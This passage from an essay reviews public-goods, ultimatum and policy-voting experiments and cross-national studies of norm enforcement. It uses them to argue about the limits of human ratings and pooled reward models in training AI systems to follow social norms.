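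Contributions rose as soon as punishment became possible, so many players must have foreseen one of its effects, that free riding would now cost them money. Although this was an equilibrium effect, it was easy to predict because each player only had to imagine being punished.

It is harder to see why cooperation collapses when nobody can punish. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) asked 140 people how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. About 55% gave more when others gave more, and only 23% gave nothing in every case. But many in the first group wanted to give slightly less than the others. If everyone gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions that start at 10 tokens each fall to 8 in the second round, 6.4 in the third and about 1 in the eleventh. Nobody wanted that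 result, but the cause is hard to see in a single contribution, because giving 8 tokens when others gave 10 looks quite generous.

### Did the players understand the game?

Some of these contributions may have been mistakes. In *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2013), some of the 236 participants put tokens into a "black box" that returned an amount set by a formula. They didn't know that their tokens affected anybody else, yet they gave about as much as people in the ordinary game. Other participants, who were shown how their contributions benefited the group, gave less. When giving everything would have earned a player the most, players still kept some tokens.

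If contributions are mostly errors, they may decline just because people learn how to earn more. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) adds support for this explanation. Participants fell into the same types as in games with people, including the type that matches what others give, even when they knew they were playing with computers that could not benefit.

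Wang and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They trained participants more thoroughly and checked whether participants knew which choice would earn them the most. These participants gave significantly more when playing with people than with computers, so confusion cannot be the whole explanation. Confusion also doesn't easily explain punishment, because a confused player might put tokens in the wrong place but has no obvious reason to pay to hurt the people who gave least.

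The dispute affects the second premise. If players were confused, the experiments are weaker evidence about norms but stronger evidence that people overlook what produces a group's earnings. The players had written instructions, groups of only four and a single formula. A rater who reads one answer about a quarrel between neighbours has much less information.

### Choosing to live with sanctions

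In the experiments described so far, the experimenter decided whether players could punish. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let the players decide. Before each of 30 rounds, 84 people chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members could not. After each round, everyone could see what members of both groups had contributed and earned.

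In the first round, only 37% of players chose the group with sanctions. In the final rounds, according to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who later adapted the design, 92.9% were in that group and 86.1% of players gave at least 15 of their 20 tokens. So most players misjudged the sanctions at first and changed their minds after experiencing the results.

Players who later moved to the group with sanctions may not have learned why the sanctions worked. Someone who moved in the tenth round joined a group that was already cooperating, and only had to notice that its members were doing well. This is a small version of the copying between groups that Henrich described. It requires a successful group to copy, which the first third of the players created before the others could see any benefit.

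Voting is more demanding because the result applies to the whole group, so nobody can wait to see how others fare. In *Who to punish?*, Ertan, Page and Putterman (2009) let groups vote separately on whether to allow punishment of members who gave less than average and of members who gave more. No group allowed punishment of high contributors, but most eventually allowed punishment of low contributors, and these groups had both high contributions and high earnings. Over several votes, people found a better rule than the unrestricted punishment used in most experiments.

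The groups in *Choosing the carrot or the stick?*, by Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2010), did less well at choosing what would keep people contributing. They could add rewards or punishments to the game, and they typically voted for rewards, although punishment was better at keeping contributions high. This need not have been a mistake, since people may reasonably prefer a pleasant group to a slightly richer one.

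Voting on a rule can also change its effect. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found that the same rule raised cooperation more when players had chosen it than when a computer imposed it. Their design accounted for the possibility that people who vote for a rule would have responded to it better anyway. Someone who judges a rule on paper doesn't know how the group will come to adopt it, and this partly determines the rule's effect.

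### When punishment is worth its cost

Higher contributions do not always make a group richer, because punishment destroys tokens. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, had 207 people play in groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds. Groups that could punish earned less than groups that could not over 10 rounds, but more over 50, because players in the longer games punished heavily at the beginning and rarely needed to later.

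Whether group members judge punishment to be worthwhile thus depends on when they are asked. Suppose punishment costs each member four tokens per round for the first ten rounds, then earns each member four extra tokens per round. Compared with having no punishment, everyone is 40 tokens worse off after ten rounds, even after 20, and 120 tokens ahead after 50. A member reporting honestly after the tenth round would say that punishment had only done harm.

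Even when punishment helps a group, it may not help the punisher. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 people play a repeated game in pairs. Players could cooperate, defect, or pay one unit to take four from their partner. The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of choices in one version of the game, but it did not raise average earnings. The people who earned most tended to punish least, and usually responded to a partner's defection by defecting in return.

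This does not establish that punishing caused people's low earnings, since anyone who meets many defectors will earn less and also have more reason to punish. Pairs also have an alternative to punishment, because a player who stops cooperating hurts only one partner. In a larger group, a player who stops contributing to the common pool hurts everyone, including those who contributed. Still, the result is what we would expect from second-order free riding. People who consider only their own earnings will often conclude that they should leave punishment to others, and they may be right that they earn more that way.

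In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that people will pay to punish in a laboratory but found little evidence that such punishment sustains cooperation elsewhere. In the small societies that anthropologists have studied, people rely more on ridicule, gossip and avoidance, which demand little of the punisher, or they organize sanctions together. Outside the laboratory, targets can also retaliate. When Nikiforakis (2008) allowed this in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, targets retaliated against about a quarter of punishments, contributors became less willing to punish, and cooperation broke down.

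Anonymity is another difference. Raihani and Bshary point out that in ordinary life people can seldom be sure that nobody is watching or that they will never meet someone again. Wrongly treating a lasting relationship as a single encounter may cost more than the opposite mistake, so people may bring generous habits into the laboratory. (They do adjust, since they cooperate less when they know that a game will soon end.)

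Researchers have replied to Guala with field evidence. In *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2014), actors littered in a German railway station. Some bystanders confronted them, and people were also less willing to help someone they had seen littering. When people had a chance to withhold help, they were less likely to confront the offender. The Turkana punish cowardice in raids much more severely than these bystanders punished littering, but they do it as a group.

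So Guala is probably right that lone individuals who punish strangers at great loss to themselves do not sustain most norms. This matters less for the second premise, which concerns whether people see what enforcement achieves. Someone who sneers at a litterer gives up almost nothing, but is no more able than someone who gives up a lot to see any effect on litter in the station next month.

The largest recent experiment suggests that even specialists have trouble predicting the effects of punishment. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss, depending on features such as whether players could talk to each other and how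 many rounds they played. Statistical models predicted the results of new experiments better than laypeople or experts did.

### A rule that looks worse in every case

A person can understand every possible outcome of a rule and still misjudge the rule. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, tested this by having people choose between two versions of a two-player game. The better version taxes cooperating slightly and defecting more heavily.

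| What a player and the partner do | Player's earnings without the tax | Player's earnings with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 3 | 2 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 11 | 7 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 |

The tax makes the player poorer in every row, but defecting always earns two points more than cooperating without the tax and one point less with it. Two self-interested players would therefore both defect without the tax, earning 5 each, and both cooperate with it, earning 8 each. *Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy* (Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini, 2025) separates the direct effect of such a reform, with everyone's behaviour held fixed, from the indirect effect of people changing what they do. Here the direct effect is a loss of four points, from 5 to 1, and the indirect effect is a gain of seven, from 1 to 8.

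Participants at Brown University and the University of California, Berkeley, played the untaxed game before choosing between the two versions. In one treatment, 53% chose the untaxed version. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) repeated this treatment with 120 people in Valencia, as part of the 1,104-person experiment in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, and 72.5% chose the untaxed version. The instructions never used the word "tax", so a dislike of taxes cannot explain the result.

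A short calculation shows how much foresight the right choice required. Let $p$ be the chance that the partner cooperates without the tax and $q$ the chance that the partner cooperates with it. A player who intends to defect without the tax and cooperate with it can expect to earn $5+6p$ and $2+6q$. The tax is better if

$$2+6q>5+6p, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q-p>\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The player has to believe that the tax will raise the rate of cooperation by more than 50 percentage points. In the Valencia experiment, the tax raised it by an estimated 53 to 98 points, depending on the round and on who had chosen the rule. But just over half of the voters underestimated cooperation under the tax, and 78% overestimated cooperation without it. Both errors made the tax look less useful. Dal Bó and colleagues had already found that people foresee changes in their own behaviour better than changes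 in other people's.

But rejecting the tax can be the better choice. Nunnari and colleagues recruited 701 people in the United Kingdom and told them how well their next opponent had done on an 18-question reasoning test. Against opponents who had solved 15 problems, the best plan was to choose the tax and cooperate, which earned 8.00 points on average, compared with 6.58 for defecting without the tax. Against opponents who had solved three, defecting without the tax earned 8.39, compared with 7.22 for cooperating under the tax.

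These averages imply that the low scorers cooperated about 57% of the time without the tax and 87% of the time with it, a rise of only 30 percentage points. If they had played each other at those rates, they would have averaged about 7.3 points without the tax and 7.1 with it. A reform that relies on people changing their behaviour brings little benefit until they do. The low scorers might have adapted with practice, because they had played the taxed game only briefly and had never seen how their opponents responded to it.

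People make similar judgments about real policies. *Equilibrium Neglect and Political Feasibility* surveyed residents of six American metropolitan areas about congestion pricing, which charges drivers for using busy roads. Respondents underestimated how much it would reduce traffic, and the more pessimistic ones tended to oppose it. When Nunnari and colleagues asked their participants what would follow from a higher minimum wage, they mentioned an average of 0.9 indirect effects, such as firms raising prices or closing. For a cut in immigration, the average was 0.4. Raters of chatbot answers are seldom asked directly about consequences, as these participants were.

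Explanation helps somewhat. Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026) found that Americans and environmental economists hold very different beliefs about what environmental policies do. For example, typical respondents thought environmental standards raise energy bills less than market-based policies do, but the economists disagreed. Educational videos affected people's support for the policies and closed some of the gap.

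Changing the rule can help more than explaining it. Ghidoni and colleagues tried a "priority" rule that rewards anyone who cooperates alone and fines anyone who defects alone. It swaps the untaxed game's earnings of 3 and 11, so the lone cooperator gets 11 and the lone defector gets 3. Only 30% voted against this rule, compared with 72.5% against the tax. Both rules lead self-interested players to cooperate, but people can see the advantage of the priority rule without predicting what anyone else will do. Even a person who expects everyone else to keep defecting has a reason to vote for it.

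### Judging a rule before and after living with it

Ghidoni and colleagues held a second vote after five more rounds. Opposition to the tax, and to a version that combined it with priority rewards, had fallen by 13 to 18 percentage points, but a majority still rejected the plain tax. Opposition to the priority rule did not change.

People learned mainly about the rule they had just played under. Among those who had voted against the new rule, the ones who played under it anyway raised their estimate of cooperation under it by about 15 points. The ones who stayed with the old rule lowered their estimate for that rule by about 10 points. Neither group changed its estimate for the other rule much.

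Another group in Valencia started with the better rule, the tax combined with priority rewards. Cooperation was high under this rule, but after five rounds 60.8% voted to abandon it. Cooperation and earnings fell sharply where the switch went ahead. The voters had never seen how people behaved without the rule. Henrich made the same point about people who have only lived with one custom.

This may be why experience changed so many more minds in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Their players had 30 rounds instead of five, and after each one they could compare the two groups. They could also switch groups without having to persuade anyone. Because the experiments differ in several ways at once, they cannot show how much each difference mattered. But they suggest that people are unlikely to learn a good rule's value just by living under it if they can't see the alternative.

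A rater comparing two answers at first sight knows less than the voters in Valencia did. The voters had a complete list of payoffs and had already played one of the games. The rater sees two pieces of text and has to imagine what rule each would amount to if the model always answered that way, and how people would respond to that rule.

These results also complicate one remedy for the reference letters, having applicants compare rules instead of single letters. Suppose applicants vote on whether to have a rule of honesty, and one of them expects that without it only 300 referees, including their own, would inflate letters. By the earlier figures, that applicant expects to be 4 points better off without the rule and will vote against it. If everyone then inflates, the applicant loses 10 points. The Valencia voters made the same mistake of expecting too much good behaviour without the reform.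 Asking raters about rules instead of single outputs helps only if they can predict, or are shown, how people behave under each rule.

Most people erred in the same direction, so collecting more votes would not have corrected the mistake. A majority vote in Valencia would have rejected the tax, and a reward model trained on the same choices would have learned to score the untaxed game higher.

The second premise is therefore strongest for rules whose benefits depend on other people changing their behaviour, and weaker for breaches that people already resent. Students in Zurich did not need to see cooperation collapse to be angry with a free rider, and no group in the voting experiment had to learn that punishing generous members was a bad idea. First-sight ratings should record these reactions fairly well.

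Later ratings would be better only if users gave them after the norm's benefits had appeared. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to inflate reference letters and surveys its users a month later. Applicants would report that their letters had become less flattering, while employers might still be discounting every letter out of habit. As in the ten-round games, the drawbacks would have appeared by then, but most of the benefit would not.

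## How societies differ in keeping and enforcing norms

Most of the players in these experiments lived in western Europe or the United States. People elsewhere sometimes react differently to free riders, and the same reaction can have different results. Both differences matter for a model that learns from raters in several societies.

*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) tested 1,762 adults from 15 populations, including foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and wage workers in Missouri. The players divided a day's wage. In one game, the first player offered the second a share, and the second could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. In another, a bystander could give up a tenth of a day's wage to take three tenths from someone who had shared too little.

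In every population, people punished unequal offers more often than equal ones, but some populations punished far more than others. Over 60% of people in four populations rejected an offer of one tenth of the money, compared with fewer than 15% in five others. The share of bystanders who would punish someone for giving nothing ranged from about 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania to over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. Populations that punished more also gave more to strangers when nobody could punish them for giving little. Surprisingly, some people in six of the 14 non-student populations rejected offers of more than half.

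### Punishing the people who give most

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) tested whether cooperation and punishment differ between societies. They had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the four-player public-goods game, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. They found some antisocial punishment in all 16 cities, which means punishing people who contribute at least as much as the punisher. Students in Boston and Melbourne did very little of it, but students in some other cities punished generous players as harshly as free riders.

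The effect on cooperation was large. This table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

When nobody could punish, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston. Allowing punishment nearly doubled contributions in Boston but did not change them in Muscat. Before subtracting losses from punishment, each player in Muscat would have earned about 26 tokens per round with or without the option to punish, so the option only reduced their earnings. Across the 16 cities, contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was more common, with a correlation of −0.90.

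Revenge probably explains much of this. Players did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. People who had just lost tokens to punishment spent more on punishing high contributors in the next round. In the earlier example, the contributor who punished a free rider finished with 19 tokens. If the free rider then spends 5 tokens on revenge, the punisher is left with 4 and the group with 76, which is less than the 80 it would have had if nobody had contributed. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some low contributors may resent do-gooders who make them look bad.

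### Honesty when nobody is watching

Societies also seem to differ in honesty, though the evidence is more mixed. In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, Gächter and Schulz (2016) had 2,568 students in 23 countries roll a die in a cup that nobody else could see into. Students earned one unit of money per point they reported, except that a six paid nothing. Honest students would claim 2.5 units on average, and students who always reported the highest-paying number would claim 5.

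Students claimed an average of 3.17 in countries with less corruption, tax evasion and political fraud than the world average, and 3.53 in countries with more. The second figure is close to the 3.47 that people would claim if they rolled twice and reported the better roll. Many people apparently prefer bending a rule to telling an outright lie. The share who claimed the maximum regardless of their roll was unrelated to a country's corruption, but fewer people were fully honest where corruption was common.

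Other experiments have found smaller differences. In the die task described in *What Deters Crime?*, the share of favourable reports ranged only from 56% in Portugal to 60% in the United States, with Germany, China and Colombia in between. *Why people follow rules* cites an experiment in which 1,138 people in five countries learned of a rule to put balls in a blue bucket, although a yellow one paid more. About 56% followed the rule, at similar rates in each country.

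*Are Some Countries More Honest than Others?* suggests that the conflict may arise because a norm affects behaviour only when something in the situation brings it to mind, which an abstract game may not do. Countries differ more consistently when an experiment is about taxes or bribes. If so, raters from different countries might disagree more about an inflated reference letter than their behaviour in dice games would suggest.

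### Confronting, gossiping or doing nothing

Tightness is how strong a society's norms are and how little deviation it tolerates. Michele Gelfand and colleagues compared tightness across 33 nations in 2011. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (2021), Eriksson, Strimling, Gelfand and colleagues write that tight societies have generally faced more collective threats and that their formal institutions tend to punish more. They examined whether ordinary people in tight societies also approve of harsher punishment.

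The 22,863 participants considered ten scenarios, such as someone using up a shared resource or listening to music through headphones at a funeral. They rated how appropriate it would be to make an angry remark, gossip about the person, avoid them in future, or do nothing. In some scenarios, they also rated a physical confrontation.

People almost everywhere thought that worse behaviour justified a stronger response, but countries differed in which response they rated highest. An angry remark had the highest average rating in 26 countries, and doing nothing had the highest in the other 31. Approval of physical confrontation was higher in tighter countries (a correlation of 0.50) and lower in richer ones (−0.67), while approval of gossip was higher in richer countries (0.58). Countries that approved of gossip also tended to disapprove of physical confrontation and of avoiding people, so some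 societies may use gossip where others use harsher sanctions.

Tightness had almost no correlation with approval of angry remarks (−0.05), so people in tight societies do not simply scold each other more. These figures come from opinions about imaginary cases, but people in countries that approved of a sanction also tended to report using it more often.

### Culture, institutions or local conditions

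One explanation for these differences is that people inherit norms from parents and neighbours, and keep them even when circumstances change. In the die experiment, the rules and rewards were the same everywhere, and the students were too young to have caused their country's corruption. Claims were also lower in countries that had placed stronger limits on their rulers in the 1890s. Henrich and colleagues found that the population a person belonged to accounted for 34% of the variation in the smallest offers people would accept, while age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth together accounted for 16%.

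Differences in institutions are another possible explanation. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law, and in countries where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare dodging. People who trust the courts may feel less need for revenge. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* describes the economist Herbert Gintis's attempt to link low antisocial punishment to democracy, but notes that China is an exception. Greece is also an exception, because it is a democracy and yet only students in Muscat did more antisocial punishment than students in Athens.

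People may also be responding sensibly to the conditions they live in. Where the police are no help, it may be dangerous not to retaliate when wronged. Gächter and Schulz mention that parents in a corrupt country may recommend dishonesty to their children as a way to get ahead. Someone who learned such habits for good reasons might drop them after moving elsewhere.

These explanations are hard to separate because rich countries also tend to have strong courts, less corruption and more individualist values. A sample from one place may also be a poor guide to a whole society, as Lamba and Mace's work on Indian villages shows. Eriksson and colleagues partly address this problem, since they found that ratings differed much less between cities in the same country than between countries. But cities in one country share laws and courts as well as culture, so we can't tell from this comparison which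 of them matters.

The reason societies differ in their norms affects how long ratings stay useful. If people mainly inherit their norms, ratings from ten years ago may still describe a society fairly well. If norms depend on institutions or local conditions, a reform of the courts could make those ratings outdated.

### What pooling does to norms that belong to different systems

Suppose a developer asks raters in Boston and Muscat whether someone should punish a free rider. The raters might well agree, because punishment of free riders differed much less between the 16 cities than antisocial punishment did. But a model that recommended punishment could strengthen cooperation in one city and start feuds in the other, because people in the two cities respond differently to being punished. The raters' answers would not show this difference. As with the reference letters, methods for handling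 disagreement cannot help when the raters agree.

When raters disagree, averaging their ratings can produce advice that suits none of them. Suppose someone asks how to deal with a neighbour who leaves rubbish in a shared hallway. In society A people confront offenders directly, while in society B they talk to the other neighbours, and the offender worries about their reputation.

| Advice | Score in A | Score in B | Average |
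|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the neighbour | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Tell the other neighbours | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Do nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With equal numbers of raters from each society, the logistic formula for comparisons implies that doing nothing would beat either alternative about 57% of the time. Both societies have a way to enforce the norm, but the trained model would recommend letting the breach pass in both. If many people took this advice, cooperation in the hallway could decline, as it tends to in public-goods games without punishment.

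In Eriksson and colleagues' survey of 57 countries, doing nothing had the highest average rating across all countries, 2.67 on a scale from 0 to 5, just ahead of an angry remark at 2.61. A model trained on that average would give the wrong advice by the standards of 26 countries.

In the hallway example, a developer could fix the problem by training separate reward models for A and B. Separate models would not help with Boston and Muscat if raters in both cities recommended punishment, because the developer would need to know what punishment does in each city.

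### Who the raters are

Much of the data researchers use to study norms comes from one country. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) used a well-known collection of everyday moral rules whose annotators all lived in the United States. They asked 11 language models how many people would agree with each of 400 rules, and compared the models' answers with those of 100 annotators. Nine models came closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and eight came closest to those earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year.

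Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, note that many other studies rely on the discussion site Reddit, where US users usually dominate. As an example of what such data can miss, they explain that small talk on public transport is normal in the United States, while Danes generally avoid it but consider it acceptable when the train is late.

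Ratings used in training can be similarly unrepresentative. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a finding that RLHF moved models toward the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and away from those of older and religious people.

Training a model on different people's ratings changes how it behaves. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions related to gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's.

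How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing the ratings with a majority vote. Raters who shared a gender or political outlook also disagreed with one another a good deal, which limits what a developer can achieve by adding more groups to the pool.

Raters can also choose only from the answers they are shown. Ali and colleagues cite a study of 15,000 people in five countries, which found that the answers of 21 leading models varied much less than people's preferences. If every answer about the hallway recommends a calm conversation, a rater who would rather talk to the other neighbours cannot express that preference.

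A wider pool of raters could still teach a model norms that US raters have never heard of, such as the Danish rule about late trains. But it only changes who judges, since a student in Muscat who rates one answer about a free rider sees no more of what happens afterwards than a student in Boston does.

### A personal assistant for every user

A developer could avoid pooling by giving each user a personal assistant that learns only that user's values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of a population in which everyone has such an assistant.

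User $i$ holds values $V_i$, a list of numbers that stand for positions on many questions. The assistant keeps an estimate of them, $M_i$. The values that currently work best in the user's group are $E_i$, and they change over time, either gradually or in sudden jumps. At each step, the assistant moves its estimate a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward what the user now values:

$$M_i(t+1)=(1-\lambda)M_i(t)+\lambda V_i(t)$$

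The user's values change as well:

$$V_i(t+1)=V_i+w_{\text{learn}}(E_i-V_i)+w_{\text{soc}}(\bar V_{N_i}-V_i)+\alpha(M_i-V_i)+w_{\text{explore}}\,\varepsilon_i$$

All values on the right are at time $t$. The user learns from experience what works in the group, moves toward the average of their social contacts ($\bar V_{N_i}$), and changes a little at random ($\varepsilon_i$). The term with $\alpha$ is the assistant's influence, which pulls users toward the assistant's picture of them, and that picture is always somewhat out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", although in the equations it measures how much the assistant influences the user.

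If the best norms move at a constant speed, and we leave out social contacts and random changes, the user ends up a fixed number of steps behind them:

$$\frac{1}{w_{\text{learn}}}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

The simulations usually use $w_{\text{learn}}=0.05$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.1$. The table keeps $w_{\text{learn}}$ fixed and also shows how long a user takes to adapt to a sudden change, calculated from the same equations.

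| Assistant's influence ($\alpha$) | Assistant's learning rate ($\lambda$) | Steps behind a gradual change | Steps to get halfway to a new norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 27 |

Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in. They prove that, when norms change steadily, any increase in the assistant's influence makes the user and assistant worse adapted. An assistant that learns faster does less harm. The name is a little strong for the basic model, because once norms stop changing, the assistant's pull disappears and the user eventually catches up. But users stay behind as long as norms keep changing.

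Users have little reason to notice the problem. In the model, they decide whether to use the assistant by how well it matches their own values, not how well it suits their surroundings. At the usual settings, the assistant is only ten steps behind them, and they use it more than 99% of the time.

The lag can also slow change in society if institutions follow what people already value. If institutions adjusted to people's values as fast as people learn from their surroundings, norms would change at half the speed that outside events require, and at a third of the required speed with assistants at the usual settings.

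In the model, social influence can also keep groups from settling on the different norms they need. Two people whose best values are +1 and −1, and who weigh each other's opinions as heavily as their own experience, settle at +1/3 and −1/3. As social influence grows, both move toward zero, where each gets only about 14% of the possible benefit. Personal assistants don't cause this, because their pull has vanished by the time values settle. In an extended version, however, values set by the developer pull on every user and make groups more alike even when social influence is weak. That version is closer to a single model trained on pooled ratings.

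These results depend on the strong assumptions that everybody has an assistant, all assistants and users work in the same way, and nobody is born or dies. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that the model treats every change in $E_i$ as one that people should follow. If a society is abandoning protections for human rights, an assistant that holds its users to their earlier values might do some good.

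The learning term matters most for norms with group-level functions. It assumes that each user's own experience leads toward the values that work best, and that holding those values benefits the user whatever other people do. Both assumptions fail for the reference letters. Each applicant learns from experience that inflated letters get better results, so learning would move everyone away from the honesty norm that benefits them all. An assistant that held its users to last year's standard of honesty would slow that shift.

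## How much one person's judgment can say about the group

An applicant who learns only from results will drift toward inflated letters. A rater has also learned from years of other people's praise, complaints and arguments, and some of that may affect the rating. The third premise, that a rating records what one person notices in one output, leaves this out. How much we can learn about the group from a rating depends partly on what raters think they are being asked.

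### Judging by a standard

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that most ratings used in training are "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, in which raters assess how well an answer follows instructions or how harmless it is, not how good it is overall or how much they would enjoy it. Similarly, a judge at a dog show can give first prize to a terrier without wanting to take it home. On this view, developers misdescribe RLHF when they say it aligns a model with people's preferences.

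The argument weakens the third premise because people usually learn their standards from others. Even personal preferences are partly social. The paper notes that people sometimes follow a norm only for convenience, but that a norm can also become part of what someone wants, as when a feminist wants others to respect a norm of equality.

According to the paper, a comparison can also measure different things: what would be best for the rater, or what the rater thinks best once moral and legal considerations count. In one of its examples, developers ask users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence about enjoyment but poor evidence about whether a model should write such stories. An applicant might likewise give different answers to "Which letter would you rather have?" and "Which letter is more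 honest?"

A standard can only help with what raters can recognize. If most raters do not notice an antisemitic trope, a model trained on their judgments of harmfulness will not learn to avoid it. For the reference letters, honesty is a more useful standard than harmlessness because a rater who knows what the referee thinks can tell which of two letters is more honest. To tell which is more harmful, the rater would have to know how inflated praise affects all the other applicants.

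### What the question asks for

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play. In the extension role, they answer as the developer would, so the developer can overrule any answer that seems wrong. In the evidence role, they tell the developer something it doesn't know, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, their answers count because of who they are. Like a small legislature, they make decisions that the developer has a reason to follow even if it disagrees.

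The wording of a question can suggest one of these roles. The questions below adapt Coyne's examples to the reference letters.

| Role | Question | What the answer should reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which letter better fits company policy? | The developer's view |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know about hiring, would letters like this do harm? | The rater's knowledge |
| Evidence about a community | Would most people find this letter acceptable? | The community's norm |
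| Authority | Should the system be able to write letters like this? | The raters' decision |

Each role also calls for different raters. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was aligned to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening makes sense for extension, but it would defeat the purpose of asking about a community's norms, because it removes people who know a norm that the developer doesn't. For authority, the raters should be a random or representative sample of the public, and disagreement among them is not a sign of error.

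Many instructions don't tell raters what role to judge from. The InstructGPT raters had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater might take this as a question about company policy, another as a question about what the public would accept, and a third as a request for a personal opinion. Coyne calls the result fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why raters often disagree. A reward model trained on such ratings averages the answers to different questions.

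Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role to suit the task. Raters should give evidence about facts when asked whether a medicine's dose is correct, and evidence about their community when asked whether a word is offensive. On political controversies, they should exercise authority instead of giving evidence. Norms with group-level functions don't fit neatly into this scheme. Ordinary members can say what their community approves of, but what a norm does for the community is a separate, factual question. In the large punishment experiment described earlier, even experts predicted effects less well than statistical models did.

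The authority question also helps with such norms because asking raters what the system should be able to write brings them closer to judging a rule for many letters. Judging a rule of that kind was one of the changes that led selfish applicants to choose honesty.

Wording does not control people's judgments completely. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this with a simple driving game. People compared pairs of short routes on which a vehicle gained or lost points. One route might collect more points sooner while the other reflected better decisions for reaching a distant goal. Changing only the question moved people toward the intended way of judging, but the effect was clear only for some of these ways and in some settings. Training people worked better, except when they had to apply it to a new game, which the researchers suspect was too tiring. A paid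 rater who moves from recipes to legal disputes to reference letters has a similar problem.

### When people know that an AI will learn from them

Raters may also consider more than the answer they are rating, even without special instructions, because they know a model will learn from what they do. Psychologists have tested this with the ultimatum game, in which rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. Henrich and colleagues used the same game in their study of 15 populations.

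In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 proposals for dividing $10. Each proposal offered the participant between $1 and $6, and half supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a picture of a webcam with a caption reminded them of this in every round. These participants rejected low offers ($3 or less) more often than the control group did, but accepted fairer offers about as often. The reported statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations for the low offers, which is a small to moderate effect.

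Participants who expected to meet the AI might have rejected low offers simply to increase their own future earnings. A second experiment, with 335 people, therefore added a group who learned that only other participants would meet the AI. This group rejected low offers about as often as the people who expected to meet it themselves, and both groups rejected more low offers than the control group, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Both also rejected somewhat more of the fairer offers, mainly those of $4.

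Participants received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected every low offer gave up only about five cents on average.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), one of two later papers that extended the result, reported five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU. People again trained the AI to be fair whether or not they stood to benefit. When participants returned for another session in which their responses would not train anything, those who had trained an AI still behaved differently from those who had not.

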